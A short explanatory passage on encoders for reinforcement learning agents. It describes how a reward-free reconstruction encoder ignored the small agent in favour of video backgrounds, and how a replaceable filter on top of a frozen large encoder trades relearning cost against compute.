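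But an encoder trained without a reward doesn't necessarily keep everything. When Rudolph and colleagues trained an encoder to reconstruct images of the point maze with video backgrounds, the encoder grouped images by background and largely ignored the agent, which covered very few pixels.

Another option is to put a small, replaceable filter on top of a large, frozen encoder, as in CausalDreamer and the system of Toso and colleagues. If the task changes, only the filter needs retraining, and whatever it discarded is still in its input, provided the large encoder captured it. This reduces how much the agent has to relearn but doesn't make the agent smaller, because it still has to run the large encoder at every step.
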